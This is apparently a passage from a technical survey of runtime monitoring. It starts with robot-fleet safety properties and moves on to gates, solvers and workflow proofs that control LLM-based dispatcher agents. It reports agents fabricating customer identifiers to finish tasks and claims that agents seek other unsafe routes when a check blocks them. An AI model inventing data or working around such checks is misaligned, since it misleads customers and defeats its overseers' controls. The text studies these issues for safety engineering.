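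| Step | Event | Robots inside | R1 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 1 reserves | 0 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 | Robot 1 enters | 1 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | The cameras wrongly report "empty", and the controller frees the junction | 1 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | Robot 2 reserves | 1 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5 | Robot 2 enters | 2 | Violated | Undecided |
| 6 | Robot 1 leaves | 1 | Violated | Undecided |
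| 7 | Robot 1 enters again without reserving | 2 | Violated | Violated |

Neither monitor ever reports "satisfied", because a run without a violation so far can still go wrong.

The table assumes that the R1 monitor detects every robot entering and leaving. If it relied on the camera network, it would count no robots inside after step 3 and one after step 5, and would miss the collision. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) treat this as partial observation. An observer can conclude that a fault occurred only if it occurred in every run that fits the observations. If the cameras later film two robots leaving a junction that supposedly held one, the monitor can infer the violation at that point. Bollig shows that such a delay may have no upper limit, even when the fault is certain to be detected eventually. Here, the delay lasts as long as the robots stay inside. The floor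 plates proposed earlier would reveal the second robot at once.

### R2 needs a deadline

A monitor for "order 17 eventually arrives" can report "satisfied" when the order arrives, but it can never report "violated". R2 requires every order to arrive eventually, so its monitor can't report "satisfied" either, because the next order may get lost. Bollig calls a property monitorable if every observed beginning can continue in some way that leads to a definite verdict. R2 is not monitorable in this sense, although all safety properties are.

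The one-hour deadline suggested for R2 in the first section makes the monitor useful. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request at time 20 that needs a response within 30 time units. If no response comes, the verdict is "undecided" up to time 50 and "violated" afterwards. No event marks the moment the deadline passes, so the monitor needs its own clock to detect a late order.

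Some researchers keep the open-ended promise and make the verdict less definite instead. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that replace "undecided" with "presumably true" or "presumably false". In a busy warehouse, some order is always open, so a monitor that counted every open order as a failure would never give a favourable verdict. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) handles such overlapping requests by comparing how long open requests have waited with the waits observed earlier in the run. If past orders took up to 30 minutes and no open order is older than 20 minutes, the monitor would report "presumably true".

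*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) goes further and describes a monitor that always returns true or false, with a level of confidence. This is a soft guarantee for R2, but it requires the system to be a finite Markov chain, which moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. The probabilities don't have to be known, but a route policy that keeps learning would change them and so violate this requirement.

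A monitor can check R3, the limit on the mean delivery time, only if the mean covers a fixed period such as a day. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that no finite number of observations can refute a claim about the long-run average response time, though a single response above a claimed maximum is enough to refute that maximum.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can also monitor the conditions on which a proof depends. The proof of R1 depends on assumption A, that the camera network never reports an occupied junction as empty. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposes proving a component correct under its assumptions before deployment and monitoring those assumptions afterwards. An alarm then means that the proof no longer applies, which may happen well before any harm. For example, a false "empty" report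 is harmless if no other robot is near the junction.

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that Ferrando and colleagues used monitors to detect when a robot's surroundings no longer match those assumed in its verification. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) derives such a monitor automatically from the robot's task specification. The monitor also lists the assumptions that failed, which helps in choosing a response. The controller may only need to discard the copies if radio messages are repeated, but it has to stop the robot if a brake fails.

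The monitor must also see the same events as the component. Sokolsky and colleagues point out that the software that reads the inputs may change their format. They therefore also prove that every alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumption. Errors in such input-reading software accounted for most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems.

Before monitoring a neural network, engineers have to determine which outputs the rest of the system can tolerate. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) verifies that the conventional part satisfies a property as if perception were perfect. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the property still holds, and a monitor checks the outputs against this assumption while the system runs.

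At the junction, such a check catches only some errors, because a false "empty" report looks the same as a correct one unless it comes too soon after a robot enters. If the junction is two metres long and no robot exceeds two metres per second, an "empty" report less than a second after a robot enters must be false. A false report five seconds after the robot enters would pass the check.

### Inputs unlike the training data

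When engineers cannot observe the network's errors directly, they can check whether it is operating under the conditions in which they tested it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) stresses that safety guarantees no longer apply once a system leaves its operational domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of monitor, which the table applies to the junction.

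| Type of monitor | When it would raise an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The lamps are too dim, or more robots are at the junction than the proof covers | Errors under permitted conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | An image differs from the training data, for example because the robots are a new colour | Errors on familiar-looking images |
| Out-of-model-scope | The network's internal values or outputs suggest an error | Errors with no such signs |

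The first type is the easiest to build because it needs only a light sensor or a counter. For example, the factored shield described earlier covers up to three robots around a junction, so a monitor would raise an alarm when a fourth arrives.

Out-of-distribution detection needs only the training data, but Dario and colleagues caution that it is at best a rough proxy for errors. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one. The speed of a change also matters. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with slow changes such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. Dust also builds up slowly on a lens. Each day's images may look normal, so the monitor has to compare whole weeks of images.

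Recent tests on robots suggest that such detectors miss many failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applied five of them to a learned robot policy that completed about 40 per cent of its tasks. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A coin toss would score 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks they had seen before and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. On a real robot, a detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data scored between 0.63 and 0.78. These tests involved handling objects, so a detector for a junction camera might do better or worse. At a score of 0.70, a detector equally accurate on failures and successes would miss 30 per cent of failures and raise false alarms on 30 per cent of successes, or 15,000 crossings a day.

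Monitors designed to detect task failures can do better. *RoboMonitor* (2026) detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials with a real packing robot, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of another task, it detected 11 of 12 failures. It triggered no unnecessary recovery in either set. However, 80 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per trial, because a monitor with that rate would have a 45 per cent chance of raising no false alarms.

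### When each robot sees only part of the run

Each robot can monitor R4 on its own, but monitoring R1 requires combining the robots' reports. DecAMon, a 2017 system by Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, addresses how to divide such work among several monitors in a multi-agent system.

Suppose each robot reports its own movements to a central monitor, which must state every second whether any robot has violated R1 so far. Robot 1 reports that it is inside, and nothing arrives from robot 2. Either robot 2 stayed outside, or it drove in, violating R1, and its message got lost. The monitor has received the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them.

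*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that if messages can go missing, no monitor can always answer on time, always give a definite answer and never be wrong. This holds for every violation that only the combined events of several agents can reveal. A monitor that is always on time and never wrong must sometimes answer "unknown".

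In their remedy, each robot numbers its messages and regularly sends a short summary with the time and its latest message number. The monitor can then detect lost messages from missing numbers and silent robots from missing summaries. It reports "no violation" only for the period that every robot's summaries and messages cover.

Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a surveillance swarm of four vehicles, in runs that included a lost message and a jammed vehicle. In all nine incidents, separate monitors on the vehicles wrongly gave the all-clear because each vehicle was following its own rules. An ordinary central monitor made this mistake three times, and the new protocol never did. The summaries made up less than 7 per cent of the data sent. In a separate test without the summaries, the monitor wrongly gave the all-clear in 25 of 72 verdicts.

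The swarm was small, and the protocol relies on each vehicle reporting its own events truthfully. Robots that leave the team also have to announce it, because otherwise the monitor can't distinguish a robot that has gone to charge from one whose radio has failed. This matters for requirements such as "some robot inspects every aisle each hour", where the monitor has to identify which robot was responsible for an aisle.

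Even if every message arrives, the order of events may be unclear. Suppose a message takes between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. The report that robot 1 has left arrives at 10.0 seconds, and the report that robot 2 has entered arrives at 10.1. Robot 1 left between 9.7 and 9.9 seconds, and robot 2 entered between 9.8 and 10.0, so they may have been inside together. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) allows a verdict only if it is correct for every order of events that the delays permit, so the monitor could not give one here. If the second report had arrived at 10.3 seconds, the monitor could have ruled out an overlap.

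Accurate clocks would help, since each robot could timestamp the event in its message. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) studies systems with no common clock and lets the parts communicate when they cannot check the specification separately.

Combining the verdicts of separate monitors can lose information. Suppose one monitor checks that parcel A arrives before parcel B, and another checks that B arrives before A. Both are undecided until the first parcel arrives, although no run can satisfy both requirements. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for a monitor that sees only part of a run. One of them means the monitor will never be able to decide from what it sees. This is more useful to an engineer than "undecided" because it shows that the monitor needs another sensor.

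### Five hundred false alarms a day

Suppose one crossing in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous crossings but also raises an alarm at 1 per cent of safe ones. With 50,000 crossings a day, the expected numbers are

true alarms: 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5,

false alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500.

Only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000. The monitor also misses one dangerous crossing every 20 days.

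These rates apply to whole crossings. If the monitor checks ten images per crossing and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per crossing is 9.6 per cent, and the number of crossings with a false alarm rises to about 4,800 a day.

Whether 500 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on how the system responds to them. If each one makes a robot wait ten seconds, the fleet loses 83 minutes of robot time a day, or about 0.1 per cent of the total. If a person spends two minutes on each, the work takes almost 17 hours a day, and the person may soon stop taking alarms seriously. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents, notifying a human operator was the most common way to handle violations and errors, at 30 per cent.

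Many monitors for learned components calculate a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) names few false alarms and early detection as the two aims for such a monitor. For a given score, these aims conflict because lowering the threshold can only make an alarm earlier, but also produces more alarms in runs that would have gone well.

### Can the robot still stop?

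Early alarms matter more for some failures than for others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor that treats erratic movements separately from a lack of progress, because only erratic movements need a fast response. In the warehouse, a robot stuck in an aisle endangers R2 and R3, and a delay of a few seconds makes little difference, but for R1 there may be less than a second to respond.

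A monitor that has a model of the system can report some violations before they happen. Bollig's verdicts depend only on the continuations that the model allows. In the model used for the two-robot shield, the monitor can therefore report a violation of R1 one step before it happens, as soon as both robots are committed, but by then it is too late to prevent the violation.

A useful alarm has to come while the robot can still stop. Suppose a robot drives at v = 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by a = 2 metres per second every second, twice as much as in the earlier examples. With a monitor delay of t = 0.2 seconds, it needs

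v²/(2a) + vt = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 metres.

A delay of 0.2 seconds is realistic, since RoboMonitor takes 0.18 to 0.2 seconds to process each set of observations. If a human operator takes two seconds to press a stop button, the robot needs 5 metres to stop. The protocol by Kekatos and colleagues is even slower when it has to confirm that no evidence is missing. In their tests with a destroyed relay station, its verdicts lagged by 4.3 reporting intervals on average. If an interval lasted one second, a robot would drive 8.6 metres before the verdict arrived. Such a monitor can establish afterwards whether two robots were in the junction together, but it is too slow to trigger the brakes in time.

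For a safety property, a monitor can detect every violation that its observations reveal, but it can prevent one only if a safe action remains when the alarm arrives. The owner can make this more likely by having the alarm trigger a fallback controller at least 1.4 metres before the junction. If the lamps suddenly fail, robots at least that far away can still stop in time. A closer robot will enter the junction, and it could meet another robot there if the last camera report was wrong.

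## Do these methods work for agents built on language models?

Suppose the warehouse owner adds a dispatcher built on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The dispatcher reads orders and messages from staff and decides what the fleet should do next. A program around the model treats some of its output as tool calls, requests to run a function such as "assign order 4412 to robot 9". The dispatcher's tools let it assign orders, change priorities, close and reopen aisles, and send messages.

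With the floor plates and barriers in place, R1 still holds as long as none of these tools can open a barrier. R2 is less certain, because the dispatcher might never assign an order. If an order has waited for 20 minutes, a timer could pass it to a hand-written queue.

The dispatcher also creates a new danger. Fitters sometimes close an aisle to repair the shelves, and if the dispatcher reopens it too early, a robot could drive in and injure them. The owner therefore adds another safety property, the aisle rule: the dispatcher must not reopen a closed aisle until the person who closed it has confirmed that it is clear.

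Engineers can check some parts of the dispatcher much better than others:

- The model's choice of what to do next remains unverified. The language models in the main experiment below have 9 and 20 billion parameters, far more than any of the networks described earlier from the verification contest. Nobody can write down the right decision for every possible message either.
- The workflow, meaning the order in which the program asks the model to do things, is an ordinary data structure if the developers fix it in advance. So is the format of messages between agents. A program can check both.
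- A tool call passes through ordinary code before it has any effect, so a gate in that code can stop it.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on safety rules for agents built on language models. They found no single method that gives sound and complete verdicts, copes with long plans, captures what people meant by a requirement and keeps the agent useful. The methods they cover do work for narrower purposes.

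### A gate in front of the tools

AgentSpec is a small language for rules that a program enforces while the agent runs. According to Dantas and colleagues, the response to a violation can be to block the action, log it or redirect the agent. Written in this style, the aisle rule could have three parts:

- Trigger: the dispatcher calls "reopen aisle a".
- Condition: the log contains a confirmation for aisle a, from the person who closed it, later than the most recent closing.
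- Response if the condition fails: block the call and send that person a question.

This gate is a shield that takes a log as its input. If the log is correct, the guarantee is hard for every call that passes through the gate, however the model arrived at the call. Fitters should therefore confirm by pressing a button on a handset. If the language model instead writes the confirmations from the fitters' messages, it may record "nearly done in 7" as a confirmation, and the aisle rule is then only as reliable as the model's reading of those messages.

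The gate also covers only actions that somebody wrote a rule for, though checking a rule takes milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions by household agents. Missing or imprecise rules would explain the unsafe executions it missed, since code can do damage in many more ways than a household agent with a short list of actions.

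A blocked call leaves the dispatcher without an alternative. Agent-C, another system in the review, acts earlier. A language model writes a tool call in small pieces of text called tokens. Agent-C translates rules about the order of calls into logic, and during generation an SMT solver excludes continuations that would break them. If person p was the last to close aisle a, at time s, the aisle rule becomes:

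reopen(a) at time t requires confirm(a, p) at some time t′ with s < t′ < t.

Suppose only aisle 4 has such a confirmation. Once the dispatcher has written "reopen aisle", the solver rules out "7". If the generator could only choose a different number at that point, it would reopen aisle 4, which is permitted but helps nobody. So it must also be able to go back and choose a different call, such as asking the fitters in aisle 7 how long they need.

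Dantas and colleagues report that, in tests on retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of behaviour that conformed to the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The grid robot described earlier benefited in a similar way when its shield could choose the first safe action from a list. The 100 per cent covers only the formal rules about sequences of calls, so a dispatcher that sent every robot to the wrong shelf in a permitted order would also score 100 per cent.

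### Predicting a violation

Some rules leave no safe action if the program waits until the last call. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system first published as Pro2Guard, use the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An agent that is carrying groceries at the front door after nine minutes and 55 seconds has not broken the rule, but it probably will. Their monitor estimates this risk in four steps:

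1. Experts choose statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination is a state.
2. The engineers record many runs and count how often each state follows each other state.
3. They turn the counts into probabilities. If state i occurred nᵢ times and state j followed it nᵢⱼ times, the probability of moving from i to j is (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ), where kᵢ is the number of moves from i that are possible at all. The added 1 prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because the recordings don't contain it.
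4. During operation, a model checker computes the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state. If it is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

For the aisle rule, take the state "aisle 7 closed, urgent order waiting". Suppose that at each step the dispatcher reopens the aisle too early with probability 0.06, the fitters confirm with probability 0.34, and otherwise nothing changes. The probability q of an eventual violation then satisfies

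q = 0.06 + 0.60q, hence q = 0.15.

The run stays safe with probability 0.85. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would raise an alert even though the dispatcher has done nothing wrong yet.

The alert is text added to the model's instructions that names the rule, the current state and the evidence. The model may ignore it. In household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, these alerts reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, and the agent completed 80.4 per cent as many tasks as it did without them. Dantas and colleagues call the second number a completion rate, which makes the result sound better than it is. If the agent completed half its tasks without alerts, it would complete about 40 per cent with them. A stricter version that stops the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but the number of completed tasks fell further.

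The review also cites warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. They come from simulated driving with Apollo, a system of neural networks and hand-written logic that contains no language model. The 15.84-second warning was the best result at the most lenient threshold. At that threshold, the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, and only 0.01 seconds ahead in one of those three.

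Wang and Wei also prove a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the computed probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ. But in driving, where most states last a long time, their formula would require more than 10¹⁴ observations of each state. They used 30 runs per scenario and say that this is far too few to certify anything. The theorem also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A language model's next action depends on the whole conversation, so two dispatchers in the same state may behave differently if one has just read an angry message from a customer.

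### Proofs about the workflow

If the developers fix the dispatcher's steps in advance, a program can check them before the first order arrives. AgentProof, by Dantas and colleagues, extracts the graph of steps from four common frameworks for building agents. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects, and 55 per cent broke a rule requiring a person to approve certain steps. The check took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It doesn't run the language model, so the model's size doesn't affect it.

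In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further and write the workflow in Lean, a language in which a small program checks mathematical proofs. Their library has three layers. In an example workflow, the dispatcher reads an order, finds the aisle, obtains a confirmation, reopens the aisle and assigns a robot.

The first layer checks the structure. If the step "reopen" reads a confirmation number that no earlier step produces, the check fails. The second layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition. "Reopen" might require a confirmation that names the aisle and the person, and the layer must prove that the earlier steps establish this. If the postcondition of "obtain a confirmation" guarantees only that the step returns some text, the proof fails and shows developers which requirement is unmet.

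The proof rests on an assumption about the model. For every step s and every situation Π,

if Π satisfies the precondition of s, then running s can lead to a situation Π′ that satisfies its postcondition.

The word "can" makes this theorem weak. It shows that the steps fit together and a correct run is possible, but not that the next run will be correct. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all of them succeed in only 67 per cent of runs. The third layer therefore examines recorded runs to find the step that failed. Lean can evaluate the precisely defined conditions, but another language model judges those stated only in English. A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions from the instructions for each step.

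Wang and colleagues tested whether workflows that pass these checks also perform better, using five language models on 50 hard software-repair problems and 100 questions about research papers. Workflows that passed outperformed those that failed by 14.80 per cent on the repairs and 9.07 per cent on the questions. This is useful evidence that the checks find real flaws, but the scores measure task performance, not safety. Using the failed runs to revise workflows raised the repair score by a further 7.47 per cent. Some of this gain may come from a second attempt, because the revised workflows ran on the same problems again, partly with feedback from the tests that decide whether a repair is correct.

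Many agents have no fixed workflow and choose each step in response to the last result. This leaves no workflow for a static check to examine, so the owner has to rely on the gate in front of the tools. A sensible compromise for the warehouse would be to fix the steps for reopening an aisle, where a mistake could injure someone, and let the dispatcher choose its own steps when it plans the day's deliveries.

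### Blocked calls and finished tasks

One experiment in the review suggests that gates may achieve little. A verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues conclude that enforcement reduces this share because agents look for other unsafe routes when a program blocks the first one.

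The experiment comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The agents served simulated customers of an airline and an online shop, and had to follow company rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. Two language models attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the plain design, the program executed every tool call immediately. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action, and in one of them the checking prompt included the company's rules. After three rejections in a row, the program executed the last proposal anyway. The table compares the plain design with the one whose verifier had the rules.

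| Model and tasks | Success, plain | Safe success, plain | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success did not fall in any of the four settings. For GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, it rose from 1 run in 150 to 7. These agents almost never succeeded safely to begin with, so the experiment cannot show that enforcement prevented safe success. Rejections also did little harm. Across the two designs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3 per cent of tasks in runs without rejections or technical errors, and 18.7 per cent in runs with rejections only. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since the designs with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times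 as many tokens.

The most frequent violation was an invented identifier. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted the lookup, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The run used the plain design, so no verifier had blocked anything beforehand. The case therefore doesn't fit the review's explanation that agents invent credentials to get round a block.

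The 94 per cent is also difficult to interpret. It applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where 21.5 per cent of runs succeeded, but nearly all of these (20.9 per cent of all runs) still contained a violation. Either the verifier and the later audit counted different things, or the few violations that got through were spread over nearly all the successful runs. The verifier was the same model as the agent, so the two probably also had the same blind spots.

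Sah and colleagues therefore recommend a conventional check that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. To catch "John Doe", the check would also have to compare names and postcodes with the customer's own messages. The aisle gate would work the same way, by looking up the confirmation in the log instead of asking a model whether the call seems reasonable. Sah and colleagues did not test their proposal, and they caution that much larger models may recover better from a rejected call.

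### The rule has to be right first

A gate, a solver and a workflow proof all enforce a rule exactly as written. The people who know the requirements, such as the fitters, usually state them in ordinary language, so an engineer or a language model has to translate them into logic.

*Planetarium* (2024) measured how well language models translate English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks to a computer. A program checked whether each translation was equivalent to a correct one. GPT-4o's translations looked valid in 94.4 per cent of cases, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. Dantas and colleagues report 34.2 per cent for the best specially trained model.

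The test covered only three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying objects with a gripper and painting floor tiles. Its texts described planning problems, not safety rules, and GPT-4o is now an old model. For translations into temporal logic, the review reports that 44.4 to 86.11 per cent were correct, depending on how the user helped to clear up ambiguities. The percentages will change with newer models, but the difference between looking valid and being correct matters for any safety rule, because software can detect a malformed formula but not a well-formed one that misstates what the fitters meant.

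The aisle rule shows how easily this happens. A translator might turn it into "every reopening of an aisle has an earlier confirmation for that aisle", which is well-formed and sounds right. Suppose a fitter closes aisle 7 on Monday and confirms that it is clear, and the dispatcher reopens it. On Tuesday another fitter closes the same aisle, and the dispatcher reopens it while she is on the ladder. Monday's confirmation satisfies the rule, so the gate lets the call through, and a model checker would report that the system is safe. The translation left out the conditions that the confirmation must be later than the last closing and must come from the person who closed the aisle.

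Engineers can find such mistakes by running a proposed rule on a few short histories like this one and asking the fitters which histories should be allowed. The fitters don't need to read logic to answer. However, the method finds a mistake only if somebody thinks of a history that exposes it, and checking each rule takes people's time.

### How certain is this evidence?

Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from "very low" to "high". A rating of "very low" means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven claims received this rating, including those about translation into PDDL, runtime enforcement, early warnings and safe success. Most of these seven claims depend on a single study.

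The other two claims were rated "moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety test with 2,000 cases, and the other is that language models usually write formulas with correct syntax. The better-supported findings are therefore about the problem rather than the remedies. The ratings are also generous, because the review started each claim at "high", while GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low".

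The review has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when three of its authors later repeated the search as a check, they found 11 relevant works that the review had missed and judged three of the included ones to be outside its scope. These problems matter less for claims about hard guarantees than for claims about success rates. Readers can check line by line the argument that a gate blocks every call without a valid confirmation, and that argument is no weaker because only one group has published it. How much work a gated dispatcher still gets done is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it.

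### Two dispatchers that negotiate

There is even less evidence on systems with several language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues found two studies that verify such systems, and both merge all the agents into a single automaton. None of the studies evaluated AgentSpec or the stove monitor with more than one agent.

Suppose the warehouse shares its loading yard with another company, and each company's dispatcher bargains for time at the docks. Neither can inspect the other's model, but both can agree on the form of their messages. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a program that sits between two agents and checks each message before it reaches the other side. Its invariants include these:

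- An offer's turn number is one higher than that of the previous message.
- The shares that the two agents claim never add up to more than the whole.
- Neither agent can change the deadline.
- In an auction, nobody except the auctioneer sees a bid before bidding closes.

If a message breaks such a rule, the program returns it to the sender. If a message is legal but odd, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program forwards it with a note.

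In the first experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other valued B twice as highly as A. If each takes the good it prefers, their total value is 400, the maximum. An even split of both goods looks fair but yields only 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Two Llama models each ran 30 negotiations under three conditions. The table shows the mean share of the maximum achieved in negotiations that ended in agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets.

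| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 (0.102) | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.782 (0.083) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.761 (0.093) | 0.835 (0.066) | 0.828 (0.058) |

With the fixed format alone, every negotiation ended in agreement. In free conversation, about 97 and 93 per cent did, after Albayaydh and Zhao corrected for agreements their software had missed in the smaller model's runs. The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao claim the same effect for the larger model, but with 30 negotiations per condition, a fall in the standard deviation from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be chance. Even with checks, the smaller model did little better than an even split.

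The second experiment was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. Three agents valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. With both models, the agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. This did no harm because every bid was above 65. But if a rival had bid 95, an agent that bid 100 would have won and paid 95 for an item worth 90.

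The message checks cannot prevent such a mistake, because the true value is private and a bid of 100 is a legal message. They can guarantee that the two dispatchers never agree on a schedule that allocates more dock time than is available, but not that the schedule is good or that a dispatcher represents its owner's interests. The theorem about the auction assumes that bidders pursue their own advantage, which a language model may or may not do.

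In a third experiment, three agents had to divide five tasks and succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the failures partly to a flaw in their program. They also mark some of their preprint's references as unconfirmed, so other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the numbers.

### Beliefs, goals and norms

Researchers who have long worked on multi-agent systems propose giving the language model a smaller job instead. It would be one component of an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, like the hand-written agents in the first section. Such agents have a belief–desire–intention (BDI) architecture, in which intentions are the goals the agent has committed to after filtering out unrealistic ones.

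Agiollo and Omicini defend this architecture against a trend that Ricci and colleagues call "eliminativism". Because a language model can go straight from a message to an action, developers increasingly leave out explicit beliefs and goals. This may work for a few simple agents, but according to Agiollo and Omicini it makes larger systems harder to engineer. With explicit beliefs, an engineer investigating an accident can find out whether the dispatcher believed aisle 7 was empty or knew about the fitters and reopened it anyway. These two faults need different repairs, and a long transcript of generated text may not show which one occurred.

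If the language model only turns messages into beliefs and hand-written plans choose the action, engineers can verify the plans as Kamali and colleagues did for the platoon. As with the platoon, the proof would not cover false beliefs. If the model interprets "we've left the ladder in 7" as "we've left 7", the verified plan will reopen the aisle. The agent may detect that this contradicts an earlier belief, but it cannot determine which is true, so for the aisle rule a button is still better than a message the model has to interpret.

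For several agents, the corresponding idea is an organisation with explicit roles and norms. A norm is a rule about what the holder of a role must, may or must not do. For example, the fitter who closes an aisle holds the role of its keeper, and only the keeper may allow the aisle to reopen. The norm applies to people, hand-written programs and language models, and it still applies when the owner replaces the model behind the dispatcher. A gate can enforce prohibitions on tool calls, but an obligation such as "answer the fitters within five minutes" needs a monitor with a clock and somebody to step in if the deadline is missed.

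Norms can also include exceptions. During a fire, the shift manager may need to reopen an aisle when the keeper cannot be reached. If the norm omits this exception, the gate will keep the aisle closed. Somebody has to foresee the case, and the fitters are more likely to notice the omission if the norm is a sentence they can read than if it is hidden in a model's instructions or training.

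## Which requirements tolerate a soft guarantee?

The group at the 2018 workshop asked when engineers can replace hard guarantees with soft ones, but proposed no criteria. Mascardi and colleagues report that it mainly recommended finding problems suited to learning, developing benchmarks and inviting machine-learning researchers to contribute. Regulators have had to be more specific because they must approve or reject aircraft, cars and machines.

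### Five tests

The following list combines five considerations from separate lines of work. No standard or paper contains this list. An engineer would apply it to one requirement at a time.

- Severity: how much harm can a single violation do? As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the aviation authorities of Europe and the United States both begin with learned components in less critical functions.
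- Recovery: can somebody catch the violation before it does harm, or undo it afterwards? In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if others fully and independently verify its outputs.
- Testability: can engineers show by testing that violations are as rare as they need to be? Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 how quickly this becomes impossible.
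- Exploitation: would another agent gain from finding the exceptions? The attacks on Go programs show that a player with an excellent average can lose to the same trick almost every time.
- Dependence: does the proof of some other requirement assume this one? Sokolsky and colleagues monitor such assumptions because the proof no longer applies once one of them fails.

One bad answer can be enough to require a proof, even for a requirement that otherwise looks harmless, so the answers can't be added up into a score.

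### How safety standards grade the demand

Regulators of large aircraft sort failures by their worst effect and set a tolerable rate for each class. They also assign software a design assurance level, from A for the most critical to E for software with no effect on safety. The last column of the table applies the formula for clean trials, at 95 per cent confidence, to a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

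| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Failure-free flying needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 years |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | B | 10⁻⁷ | 100 years |
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | C | 10⁻⁵ | 1 year |
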